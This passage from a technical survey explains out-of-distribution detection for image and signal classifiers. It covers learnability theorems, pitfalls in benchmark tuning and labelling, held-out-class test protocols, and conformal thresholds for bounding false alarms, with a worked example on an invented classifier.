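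They call detection learnable for a set of worlds if some training algorithm A approaches the best available detector in all of them. Let S be a sample of n familiar training inputs and H the set of detectors that A can choose from. The requirement is

average of R(A(S)) over samples S − lowest R in H ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

and the same ε(n) has to work for every world in the set. The set expresses what the developer assumes: the more worlds it contains, the weaker the assumption and the harder the task.

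Ordinary classification can meet this kind of standard for all distributions at once if H is not too flexible. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the members of H can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three.

### When detection is not learnable

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over all worlds, unless every detector in H divides familiar from unfamiliar in the same way. The obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that can come from either distribution. Take an input that is equally common among familiar and unfamiliar data. The best detector accepts it if π is below one half and flags it if π is above one half. Two worlds that differ only in π therefore need different detectors but produce the same training data. (For the same reason, familiar data alone cannot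 reveal the best rule for abstaining.)

AUROC does not depend on π, but a detector still cannot guarantee a high AUROC when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose that half the familiar images show cats and half show dogs, and that the detector cannot tell foxes from dogs or lynxes from cats. If the unfamiliar images are foxes, the best ranking treats dog-like images as less familiar than cat-like ones. Each fox then ranks as less familiar than every cat and ties with every dog, so the AUROC is 75%. If the unfamiliar images are lynxes, the same ranking has an AUROC of 25%. The familiar data give no reason to prefer this ranking to its reverse.

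Without overlap, a perfect detector exists for every world, but Fang and colleagues show that learning can still fail to find it, however much data is available. Their theorem applies when H has a finite VC dimension, every input has at least one detector in H that flags it, and there is no limit to how many inputs a detector can accept. Neural-network detectors normally meet these conditions. In the mushroom example, a perfect detector exists whether or not the pale species is listed, but the photographs do not show which of the two detectors to choose.

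Under the same theory, detection is learnable in some cases. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection with standard networks is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images can meet this condition, but the number of possible images is enormous. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and each value has 256 levels, so about 10^7,398 different images are possible. The theorem's guarantee may hold only after the algorithm has trained on nearly every familiar one.

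Another, more informative positive result assumes that an even mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data has a density between fixed positive limits everywhere in the input range, and that H has a suitable finite dimension and contains a perfect detector for each world. The error then falls almost as fast as 1/√n. This result depends largely on the lower density limit, which ensures that no part of the range is empty. Unfamiliar data must therefore be present wherever familiar data are absent, so a learner can infer the unfamiliar region from the parts of the range missing from the training set.

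Detection is also learnable for far OOD inputs if the range of possible inputs is bounded. Fang and colleagues define far OOD inputs as those separated from the familiar data by more than a fixed distance. They leave near OOD as an open question, since near cases may overlap with the familiar data. They advise designing different detectors for different situations and not expecting one to work everywhere.

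### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider these results too pessimistic, given how well detectors often do on benchmarks. They distinguish two guarantees. Detection is uniformly learnable if a developer can state in advance how many training examples will be enough in every case the assumptions allow. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always stops with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the case and has no upper limit across all cases.

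Even in the weaker form, detection cannot be guaranteed when the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap. Suppose the familiar training data is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, and let q be the probability that the resulting detector accepts a new number in that range. If the whole range is familiar, the risk is (1 − π)(1 − q). But the familiar data may have a gap around one number, with all the unfamiliar inputs at that number. The gap can be so narrow that the training sample almost never reveals it, and the risk in that case is at least πq. The larger of these two risks is smallest when q = 1 − π, where both equal π(1 − π). Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no algorithm can get below this value in every case, however many examples it uses. For the invented classifier, with π at 1%, that means 99 errors a day in the worst case, compared with 100 with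 no detector.

This example also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable whenever H is simple enough for ordinary learning and contains a good detector for each world. Here H can consist of detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except a single point. Its VC dimension is 1, so learning from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs would be easy.

Garov and Chaudhuri then propose a cautious procedure. The developer lists all the worlds that the assumptions allow and crosses out those that could not have produced the training data. The detector accepts an input only if it lies outside the unfamiliar region of every remaining world. If the true world is on the list, this detector never accepts an unfamiliar input. It also raises false alarms, and how many depends on the assumptions.

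Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the training examples are 1, 2, 2.5 and 6.

- If the only assumption is that the two kinds do not overlap, any other number could be unfamiliar, so the detector accepts only those four.
- If unfamiliar inputs are always more than 1 away from familiar ones, the detector accepts everything from 0 to 3.5 and from 5 to 7.
- If the familiar region has no holes, the detector accepts everything from 1 to 6.

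With the same training data, a detector therefore flags an input of 4.2 under the distance assumption but accepts it under the no-holes assumption. The training examples give no reason to prefer either answer.

Smoothness can take the place of a fixed distance. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which limits how fast a density f can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |x − y|^γ

with C and γ known. If the density of the unfamiliar data is smooth in this sense and is zero at every familiar point, it can be at most C r^γ at a distance r from one. Few unfamiliar inputs can then lie close to a training example, so accepting a small neighbourhood around each example is nearly safe. A smooth density for the familiar data also works, with a detector that accepts regions where training examples are dense.

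In more than one dimension, "no holes" becomes convexity: the straight line between any two familiar points stays inside the familiar region. The detector then accepts the smallest convex shape around the training examples. Convexity can fail if the data concentrate on the edge of the region. When nearly all familiar points lie on a circle, the polygon through any finite sample touches the circle only at its corners and misses almost all the rest. The problem disappears if the familiar data have a density, because the edge then carries no probability. The results are:

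| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Separation by more than a known distance | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known maximum size of the familiar region |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for either kind of data | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known maximum size of the familiar region |
| No overlap, and a convex familiar region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
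| No overlap, a convex familiar region and a density for the familiar data | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The right-hand column rests largely on a "no free lunch" theorem, which Garov and Chaudhuri carry over from ordinary learning theory. Suppose the assumptions allow arbitrarily large sets of inputs to split into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way, and don't restrict how common each input is. Then no fixed number of training examples is enough. For example, suppose an algorithm trains on 10,000 examples, and a random 20,000 of 30,000 inputs are familiar. The training examples include at most 10,000 of the familiar inputs, so the detector has no way to tell the remaining 10,000 or more from the 10,000 unfamiliar ones. Its risk in the worst case is at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2. When π is 1%, this lower bound is also 1%, which a detector can match by accepting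 every input.

A minimum distance does not prevent this, since the 30,000 inputs can be far apart. A limit on the size of the familiar region does, because only so many widely spaced points fit inside it, but that number grows very fast with the number of dimensions n. The proof divides the region into fewer than (2√n × R/τ)^n small cubes, where R is the maximum size of the region and τ the minimum distance, and requires enough examples to reach every cube that matters. If R is ten times τ, there are at most 800 cubes in two dimensions and about 10^18 in ten. To keep false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence, about 155,000 examples are enough in two dimensions and nearly 10^21 in ten. Real data may fill only a small part of the space and need far fewer examples, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

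Knowing the shape of the familiar region can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from examples of one kind only, and notes that the two-way version of OOD detection is such a problem. The developer knows a class of possible familiar regions. The detector considers every region in the class that contains all the training examples, and accepts only the points those regions share. The paper builds on the known result that a uniform guarantee exists exactly when the set of all intersections of finitely many regions in the class has finite VC dimension.

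Boxes pass this test, since the intersection of boxes is a box. If each of ten measurements stays between unknown limits for familiar inputs, the detector accepts whatever falls inside the smallest box around the training data. A standard calculation, (20/0.05) × ln(20/0.05), gives about 2,400 examples for the same 5% and 95% as before. Half-planes fail the test, because intersecting them can produce polygons with any number of sides. So a developer who knows only that a straight line separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs has no guarantee of finding that line from familiar examples alone, although examples of both kinds would make the task easy. Ben-David and colleagues also show that the condition becomes stricter if the region the detector accepts must belong to the class. For some classes, only a randomized algorithm can then succeed.

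### New classes that closely resemble the old

Most of these guarantees require unfamiliar inputs to be some distance from familiar ones, or at least to be rare near them. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that this assumption is unreliable for almost all real systems. They prove that when a finite training set is drawn at random from a population with at least two labels, there is always some probability that the next input has a label missing from the training set.

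The theorem establishes less than the unavoidable risk of overlap they describe. In their set-up, the image determines the label, so no image can be both familiar and unfamiliar. An image whose label is missing from the training data need not resemble the training images. The probability that a label is missing can also be tiny. For example, a class that makes up one in 1,000 inputs has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being absent from 10,000 random examples.

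Their practical argument is stronger. Real training sets are not random samples, especially with respect to time. A collection of disease images made today cannot include a disease that appears next year, and the new disease may look much like a known one. They contrast this with Second World War aircraft, where the list of types is fixed, so the date of collection makes no difference.

To measure the danger, Yang, Yu and Desell built what they call the adjacent OOD task. From each dataset, they held out a random quarter of the classes as unfamiliar and trained on the rest, so the unfamiliar images share the subject, style and source of the familiar ones. Their datasets include one of seven facial expressions, one of 196 car models and one of 101 dishes.

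One detector used SimCLR, which trains a network without labels by having it match altered copies of the same image, and scored each input by its distance to nearby training examples. When trained on faces, it had an AUROC of 99.7% at telling them from CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 52.0%, close to chance, at detecting faces with expressions held out of training. For cars, the AUROC fell from 98.1% to 52.5% in the same comparison. An ordinary classifier trained with labels and scored by its maximum softmax probability did better on held-out categories, but its AUROC was still only 71% for faces, 69% for cars and 79% for food.

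Their explanation is "label blindness". A network can match copies of a face by its shape and hair without representing its expression. They prove that if the training task depends only on features that are independent of the labels, and training discards everything the task does not need, the network keeps no information about the labels. No score computed from the network can then detect a new label. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. On CIFAR-10, whose classes look very different from each other, the same SimCLR detector had an AUROC of 78% on held-out classes.

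A model pre-trained on images with captions reached 81% for cars and 85% for food, depending on the score, but no more than 59% for faces. Yang, Yu and Desell point out that the pre-training captions often name car models but attach "angry" to pictures of things such as a fist.

### From the theorems to a detector in use

The impossibility theorems show that for every training algorithm there is some world in which its detector fails. An operator faces only one world, and usually nobody has chosen it to defeat the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have favourable properties, and they propose studying the average risk over possible worlds instead of the worst. The AUROC of at least 98% that Barkley and colleagues found on far OOD images is consistent with the theorems. A detector can also fail the formal definition of learnability and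 still be useful. For example, one that always misses 30% of unfamiliar inputs, however much data it receives, still catches the other 70%.

The theorems imply that, without some assumption about the unfamiliar inputs, a supplier cannot prove that a detector will catch all of them with few false alarms. An operator can ask what the supplier is assuming and whether anyone has checked it.

Assumptions about familiar data are the easiest to check. Running a detector on new images of a familiar kind shows how many false alarms it raises, and so whether the region it accepts is too small. A sensor's range limits the size of the familiar region. Convexity is easy to test in raw pixels, and it usually fails because the average of two photographs is a double exposure, which few classifiers would receive as a normal input. Smoothness is harder to test because any finite sample is compatible with a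 density that changes sharply between the examples.

A developer cannot fully verify assumptions about unfamiliar data. Labelling a random sample of incoming inputs lets the developer estimate π and measure how close the unfamiliar ones come to the training data. A single unfamiliar input closer than the assumed minimum distance disproves the assumption, but no number of distant ones can prove that it holds for kinds that have not yet arrived. Without labels, the developer cannot make even this check. Balachandran acknowledges that the guarantee for his own method of resetting a detector's threshold also depends on a condition that unlabelled data cannot verify.

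Developers can sometimes rely on what they know about the source of the inputs instead of a test. A museum that classifies wartime aircraft may have good reason to think its list of types is complete, and a factory can fix the camera and lighting and control what passes in front of the lens. The developer of an app that accepts any photograph from the public has neither advantage, and can test the detector only on the kinds of unfamiliar image that someone has thought to collect.

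## Choosing the unfamiliar cases to test on

Most developers take their unfamiliar images from a public benchmark. OpenOOD, first released in 2022, standardised which collections to test against each familiar dataset, and NINCO, from 2023, uses images checked by hand. These benchmarks let researchers compare methods on equal terms, but an operator needs to know the miss rate on the unfamiliar cases of one particular deployment. That rate can be far from the published figure, even for the same detector.

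### Tuning and testing on the same source

Many detectors can't run until a developer has used some unfamiliar data to choose a constant in the score, weight several scores or train a small classifier on the network's features. As a precaution, developers usually tune on one half of an unfamiliar dataset and test on the other. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, argue that this stops a detector from memorising individual images but not from learning to recognise the dataset. If all the unfamiliar images are close-ups of surfaces, a detector can do well on the second half by recognising surfaces, without being any better at detecting a new kind of animal.

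To measure the effect, Lee and Kang split the familiar images into halves A and B, and each unfamiliar dataset into two halves as well. They then tested on B and the second half of one unfamiliar dataset, after fitting the detector under one of two protocols:

- The within protocol fits it on A and the first half of that same dataset.
- The hold-out protocol fits it on A and the first halves of all the other unfamiliar datasets.

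The test images are identical, so any difference comes from whether the fit had access to the tested dataset. Lee and Kang ran the comparison on 11 ImageNet networks with five unfamiliar datasets, and on six designs of CIFAR-100 network with six. The average AUROCs were:

| What the developer fits | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
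| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, tuned on a designated validation dataset | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| A linear fit on 13 summary scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| A linear fit on the features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. For the linear fit on features, the FPR95 rose from 5.0% under the within protocol to 35.3% under the hold-out protocol on ImageNet, and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100. An operator who trusted the first ImageNet figure would expect the invented classifier to miss 5 of its 100 unfamiliar cases a day, but it would miss about 35. On CIFAR-100, the score with nothing fitted did better than the linear fit on a new source, with a higher AUROC and a lower FPR95 (72.7%).

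Li and colleagues' oracle test, a linear classifier trained on the features of both groups, is the same kind of fit. Its high AUROC shows that a linear rule can separate one known collection from the familiar data. A detector that has to handle unknown collections may never come close to that AUROC.

The gap between the protocols depended much more on the kind of input than on the number of adjustable parameters. When Lee and Kang replaced the linear fit on 13 summary scores with neural networks of up to 540,000 parameters, the within AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the hold-out AUROC stayed at about 90%. In one experiment, the inputs to the fit were an image's distances from each of the familiar classes. The gap on ImageNet was 8.3 points with the distances in class order and 3.1 points with the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each belongs to. Class order lets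 the fit identify a dataset by the classes it lies near. For example, a collection of wildlife photographs probably lies near ImageNet's animal classes.

For linear fits, a short formula gives the size of the effect. Let L be the distance between the average familiar input and the average input of the tested dataset, in standard deviations. Let θ be the angle between the direction to the tested dataset and the average direction to the other unfamiliar datasets. Then

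separation lost under the hold-out protocol = L × (1 − cos θ)

If L is 2 and the directions coincide, the loss is zero and the AUROC is 92%. If they are 60° apart, the loss is 1 and the AUROC drops to 76%. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses across the ImageNet networks. A developer with several unfamiliar datasets can therefore estimate the loss from the fitting data alone.

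A single constant tuned on the dataset that OpenOOD designates for such choices performed within 0.02 points of one tuned under the hold-out protocol. The designated dataset is itself one of the test sets, but the other four ImageNet test sets and the other five CIFAR-100 ones had no part in the choice, which helps explain the close match. When Lee and Kang instead tuned the constant on the same dataset they tested on, the AUROC was too high by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

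Fitting on more sources narrows the gap. With class-ordered distances on CIFAR-100, it fell from 25.9 points with one other dataset to 16.8 with five, and was still falling when there were no more datasets to add. Published results should be checked for the same problem. Lee and Kang point out that the 2018 method of Lee and colleagues, which combines distances from several layers, used a separate set of layer weights for each unfamiliar dataset. Some of the gain from combining layers may therefore not carry over to new sources.

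### Rankings that change with the familiar data

A detector that needs no unfamiliar data avoids this problem, but may still fail when the familiar data change. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They turned CLIP into a classifier for each of 17 familiar datasets by supplying a list of class names. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset.

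Four of the detectors show the pattern. The maximum logit here is the image's highest similarity to any listed name. Maximum concept matching (MCM) turns the similarities into softmax probabilities and takes the highest. The Mahalanobis distance is computed from CLIP's image features, and NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of names of things not on the list.

| Familiar images | Maximum logit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
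|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| 200 bird species | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| Infographics | 100% | 87% | 81% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| Mean FPR95 over 16 datasets | 51.3% | 55.8% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| Worst of the 16 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |

The Mahalanobis distance has the lowest mean of all seven detectors, yet on ImageNet it misses slightly more than random scores would. (The means leave out a dataset of textures, because its unfamiliar images included pictures from the same collection.)

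Some of the high miss rates may overstate how poorly the detectors perform. In 12 of the 17 tests, the unfamiliar images came from a pool meant for ImageNet, and De la Jara and colleagues did not remove subjects that were also on the familiar list. A photograph of a bird could therefore count as unfamiliar even if the classifier was built for sketches that included birds. On the other five tests, the maximum logit missed at most 75% of the unfamiliar images, and a version of MCM that also uses parts of the image missed at most 68%. Each of the remaining five detectors still missed more than 80% on at least one of those tests.

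De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by two quantities that can be computed from the similarities:

level = highest similarity
sharpness = highest similarity − average similarity

Suppose there are three listed names. An image with similarities of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.20 has a level of 0.32 and a sharpness of 0.08. Another with similarities of 0.22, 0.10 and 0.10 has a level of 0.22 but the same sharpness. The maximum logit is the level. MCM depends almost entirely on the sharpness, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output, as with the two cat images.

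Whether sharpness or level is more useful depends on the familiar data. ImageNet's thousand class names are varied, and a familiar photograph usually matches one of them much better than the rest, so sharpness works fairly well. When the familiar data are photographs of 200 bird species, level, which MCM discards, separates familiar from unfamiliar photographs almost perfectly, probably because a photograph of any bird matches many of the names while other photographs match none. When the familiar data are satellite images, no class name matches an image much better than the others, and MCM does no better than chance.

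NegLabel also depends on its list of other names. It is supposed to choose names that suit the familiar classes, but about 90% of the names it chose for other datasets were the same as those it chose for ImageNet. Its FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38.4 points higher on handwritten digits.

Changing the model or class list can also change how detectors rank. In 7 of 13 settings, the best of five detectors depended on whether the model was CLIP or one of two similar models. When De la Jara and colleagues added more ImageNet classes to the list, the maximum logit's performance steadily declined relative to MCM's. An operator who extends the class list may therefore need a different detector, even if the incoming images stay the same.

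One remedy is to flag an image if its level, its sharpness or the detector's score is unusual for familiar data. On the five stricter tests, this reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. It also reduced the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3, so the choice of detector mattered much less. But De la Jara and colleagues had developed the rule with CLIP on smaller versions of those tests. When they applied it to MCM on the two other models, the averages improved, though five of the ten individual results got worse.

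Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, found that some detectors do worse than chance (an AUROC of 50%) in a new domain. Using CLIP, with ImageNet classes as the familiar cases and wildlife photographs as the unfamiliar ones, MCM had an AUROC of 97.7%. With five types of bowel tissue as the familiar classes and three others as the unfamiliar ones, its AUROC was 31.2%, meaning that in about 69% of pairs it scored the familiar tissue as the less familiar of the two. Between the same two tests, the maximum softmax probability dropped from 87.9% to 29.9% and the energy score from 98.5% to 43.6%, though the energy score stayed above 50% on two other tissue collections. The Mahalanobis distance ranked third on the wildlife photographs, behind the energy score and MCM, but was best on the bowel tissue, with 79.6%. On a collection of stomach tissue, none of the nine detectors exceeded 54.2%, so choosing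 a different one would not have helped.

Wisell and Sekeh propose to measure each detector on a small labelled sample from the deployment and weight it by

weight = max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 50% gets a weight of 0. On the bowel tissue, combining all nine detectors with these weights raised the AUROC from 68.6% to 78.7%, close to the 79.9% of the best single detector. The full system uses language models to decide which detectors to run on each image, but a random choice with the same weights did as well. The gain therefore came from the labelled sample, and 50 labelled images were enough to exclude the four detectors that did worse than chance.

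The sample contained the same three unfamiliar tissue types as the test, so this is a within protocol. With only nine weights, the combination has little capacity to learn to recognise a dataset, but the result does not show how it would handle a fourth type. Building a sample of 50 can also require many more than 50 labels. If half the sample has to be unfamiliar, the operator of the invented classifier would have to label about 2,500 random cases to find the 25 needed. Labelling about 200 flagged cases would also turn up 25, but only of kinds that the present detector already catches.

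### Leaks and wrong labels

An AUROC far below 50% can also come from a mistake in the test. Balachandran found one while testing a detector that measures how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off. The test used several classes of document as familiar data and memos as the unfamiliar class, and the AUROC was 32.6%. But the network had trained on memos, and the detector's fitting data included them. The detector therefore correctly ranked memos as more familiar than new documents of the other classes, but the test counted this as failure.

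Balachandran then retrained the network without the memos. The AUROC rose to 91.1%, and with a plain Mahalanobis distance it rose from 55.5% to 93.7%. The mistake is easy to make when a developer wants a difficult test and picks a class that closely resembles the others.

A developer can look for such a leak without retraining the network by removing the suspect class from the detector's fitting data and measuring the AUROC again. Balachandran tried this on 20 deliberate leaks in image classifiers. The better of two detectors had an AUROC of 25 to 78% with the leaked class in the fitting data and 81 to 100% without it. The comparison worked on the network's last features but was less reliable on the measurements of the original document detector, where only retraining clearly showed whether there was a leak.

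A quicker rule, needing only one fit, raises an alarm when a labelled classifier separates a class almost perfectly but ordinary detectors do badly on it. In an audit of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, it raised one alarm, for CIFAR-10 images tested on a CIFAR-100 network. Balachandran attributes that alarm to the difficulty of the pair and found no leak of this kind in any of the 24. Tests that take their unfamiliar images from a separate dataset avoid the mistake almost automatically. A leak doesn't explain the tissue results either, because Wisell and Sekeh kept the three unfamiliar types out of training.

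Separate datasets can share content. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in ImageNet and in Places, a collection of scenes that researchers have long used as unfamiliar data for ImageNet. More often, the test set contains a different photograph of an object from a familiar class. The NINCO paper found that more than half the images in some popular test sets showed such objects.

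Such images make a detector look worse than it is. If a share c of the supposedly unfamiliar images are really familiar, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images gives

measured miss rate = (1 − c) × true miss rate + c × 95%

If a detector's true miss rate is 10% and one image in five is in the wrong group, its measured miss rate is 27%. Such grouping errors raise the measured rate more for good detectors than for bad ones, because a detector that misses nearly everything has a measured rate close to its true one.

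The familiar cases in a test can also contain mistakes. An earlier project relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and gave 2,597 of them none of the thousand labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two people independently examine each of these. The annotators could consult a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of the listed classes that the image most resembled. If they disagreed, a third person joined them, and all three had to agree on a verdict. They found that 655 of the images were unfamiliar and 962 contained a listed object, and they could not decide about the other 980.

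Even the earlier annotators' firm judgements were often wrong. Of the 474 images they had marked as belonging to no ImageNet class, 197 turned out to contain an object from one of the classes. The 655 unfamiliar images make up 1.3% of the validation set. A perfect detector would flag them all, and a test using the old labels would count each of those flags as a false alarm.

These 655 images became the difficult test, and the best image classifier and detector missed 64.4% of them. The best model that matches images to words, given a language model's list of names for other things, still missed about 51%. The images are difficult partly because they were collected in the same way as the familiar ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that images from elsewhere may differ in appearance as well as in subject, which gives a detector an extra clue. That may be partly why detectors do so much better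 on NINCO. Because of the careful labelling, the test leaves out the 980 undecided images, but a deployed system has to do something with images that people cannot classify either.

### Holding out classes as well as sources

A developer can get unfamiliar images from the same source as the familiar ones by leaving a class out of training. Yang, Yu and Desell tested detectors this way, and some that had looked nearly perfect on other datasets performed almost at chance.

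In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to interfaces that turn brain signals into commands. The user imagines moving, say, the left hand, the right hand or the feet, and a classifier identifies which one. The researchers left each movement out of training in turn and tested whether seven detection methods could flag it as unfamiliar.

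Many methods that work on photographs did badly. Brain signals vary so much that, for many users, the classifier was less sure about familiar movements than about the unfamiliar one. The best results came from ensembles and from a related method that takes less computation, which switches off random parts of one network and compares the predictions. They reached an AUROC of about 70% in the best cases, where the AUROC for telling the familiar movements apart was above 90%. Detection worked better for users whose familiar movements the classifier recognised well, so an average over users would hide some for whom it hardly worked. Mulder and colleagues tested only new movements, so artifacts and gradual drift in the signal would need other tests.

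Training a network for every held-out class takes a lot of computation. In *DCV-ROOD EVALUATION FRAMEWORK*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation with a form of cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, called folds, and tests on each in turn. They spread the images of every familiar class evenly over the folds but put each unfamiliar class entirely into one. In each round, a detector that trains on example outliers can use the unfamiliar classes in the other folds, but not those in the test fold.

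Urrea-Castaño and colleagues also take account of how classes are related. Suppose a network has trained on cocker spaniels and labradors. If the unfamiliar test images all show birds, the task is easy, and the result is little evidence of how well the detector would handle huskies. The researchers therefore choose unfamiliar classes from within every broader group, so that some are close relatives of familiar ones. They take the same care when dividing the familiar data. If the familiar class is "dog" but the training folds contain no shih tzus, the detector may flag a shih tzu because of how the developer divided the data, which would be a false alarm.

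Holding out classes does not replace holding out sources. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues apply their method to pairs such as CIFAR-10 and a collection of textures. A detector trained on 80% of the texture classes and tested on the rest has not been trained on the tested classes, but it may have learned to recognise the collection, as in Lee and Kang's within protocol. Holding out only sources also has a weakness, because the test may contain no classes closely related to the familiar ones.

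Urrea-Castaño and colleagues also allow developers to split unfamiliar classes between folds if the detector does not train on outliers. That is safe only if the developer also avoids using the other folds to tune a constant or choose between detectors. When a developer holds out a familiar class, the tested network has trained on fewer classes than the one the operator will install, so the result describes how well the method works on classes of that kind.

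### A protocol, applied to the invented classifier

These experiments suggest the following procedure.

1. List the kinds of novelty that the deployment could meet, using past cases and what is known about where inputs come from. Include close relatives of the familiar classes, and decide whether familiar classes with a changed appearance count.
2. Collect several sources for each kind, such as different cameras, sites or public collections. A single source cannot show whether the detector recognises the kind or only the source.
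3. Hold out one whole source at a time from every decision, including the choice of detector. For close relatives of the familiar classes, retrain the network without some of those classes.
4. Check for leaks. Search for duplicates, have two people label the unfamiliar images independently, and look for a mistake whenever an AUROC is below 50%.
5. Report the miss rate for the worst kind beside the average, with the number of images behind each, since small numbers leave wide confidence bounds.
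6. Repeat the test when the network, the list of classes or the source of the familiar inputs changes.

Suppose that the invented classifier has 20 classes and its 100 unfamiliar cases a day are of three kinds. For unrelated subjects and for screenshots, the operator collects four sources each and holds them out in turn. For new classes that resemble the listed ones, the operator trains five networks, each without four of the 20 classes. The results might be:

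| Kind of unfamiliar case | Cases a day | Miss rate | Missed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subjects | 60 | 10% | 6 | 54 |
| Screenshots | 15 | 20% | 3 | 12 |
| Classes close to the listed ones | 25 | 84% | 21 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |

The average miss rate is the 30% that the operator already knew, and it does not show that the detector rarely catches close relatives. These are a quarter of the unfamiliar cases but only 4 of the 70 that the detector flags, so an operator who listed the kinds of unfamiliar case from past flags might leave them out. A random sample of accepted cases would correct this, but only about one in 315 of them is a miss, so finding ten misses takes about 3,100 labels.

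The worst figure can also change which detector the operator chooses. A second detector that missed 35% of every kind would be worse on average, with 35 misses a day instead of the first detector's 30. But if close relatives rose to 60 cases a day and unrelated subjects fell to 25, the first detector would miss about 56 cases and the second would still miss 35. The better choice depends on how stable the mixture is and how much harm each kind of miss does, so a full test would also count the classifier's errors that each detector prevents.

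The protocol cannot give a miss rate for a kind of novelty that nobody has listed. Even the held-out classes come from the developer's list, and the next new class may resemble a listed class more closely than the listed classes resemble each other. Sampling incoming cases helps mainly with common kinds. The invented classifier receives 10,000 cases a day, so a new kind that makes up one in 100,000 cases would appear about once every ten days, and an operator who labelled every case from a single day would have about a 10% chance of finding one.

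## Setting the threshold and bounding the error rates

A measured miss rate holds only for the threshold used in the test. An operator can set the threshold using only familiar images and get a mathematical guarantee on the false alarm rate. No such guarantee exists for misses, so the operator can bound the miss rate only by testing each kind of unfamiliar input separately.

### A threshold from familiar data

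Suppose the operator of the invented classifier collects 999 familiar images that played no part in training, known as a calibration set, and runs the detector on them. To flag 5% of familiar images, the operator puts the threshold at the 50th-highest of the 999 scores. Statisticians express the same rule with a conformal p-value. For n calibration images, with higher scores meaning less familiar, the p-value of a new image x is

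p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

If 29 calibration images score at least as high as x, the p-value of x is 30/1,000, or 3%. The detector flags x if its p-value is at most a chosen level a, here 5%.

The guarantee follows from counting. If x is familiar and comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the joint ranking. The detector flags it only in the top 50 places, so the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,000. In general, for a familiar x,

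Pr[p(x) ≤ a] ≤ a

This holds for any detector, good or bad, and any type of data. It assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 images is equally likely. Exchangeability can fail if the calibration images come from the training set, or if the incoming images have changed since the operator collected the calibration set. Someone also has to remove unfamiliar images from the calibration set. Leaving the usual 1% in would lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 4.3% and let a few more unfamiliar cases through.

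Laxhammar and Falkman had built an anomaly detector with this kind of alarm rate by 2015, as Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, recount. The paper that most later work builds on is by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. They point out that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, whereas a real operator has only one. For a single set, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution:

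false-alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k is (n + 1) × a, rounded down

With 100 calibration images and a level of 10%, the true rate has about a 5.5% chance of being above 15%. With 999 images and a level of 5%, the middle 95% of calibration sets give rates between about 3.7% and 6.4%, or 370 to 640 false alarms a day for the invented classifier. An operator with an unlucky calibration set has a high rate for as long as the threshold is in use, because every image is compared with that same threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this dependence on the calibration set with the case where the calibration scores happen to be low, which tends to make the p-values of all new images low too.

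An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% for the calibration set actually in use can set a lower level, such as 3.9% with 999 calibration images. Choosing the level after seeing the scores requires a larger correction, because it has to hold for all levels at once. In an example from Bates and colleagues with 1,000 calibration images, this correction raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%.

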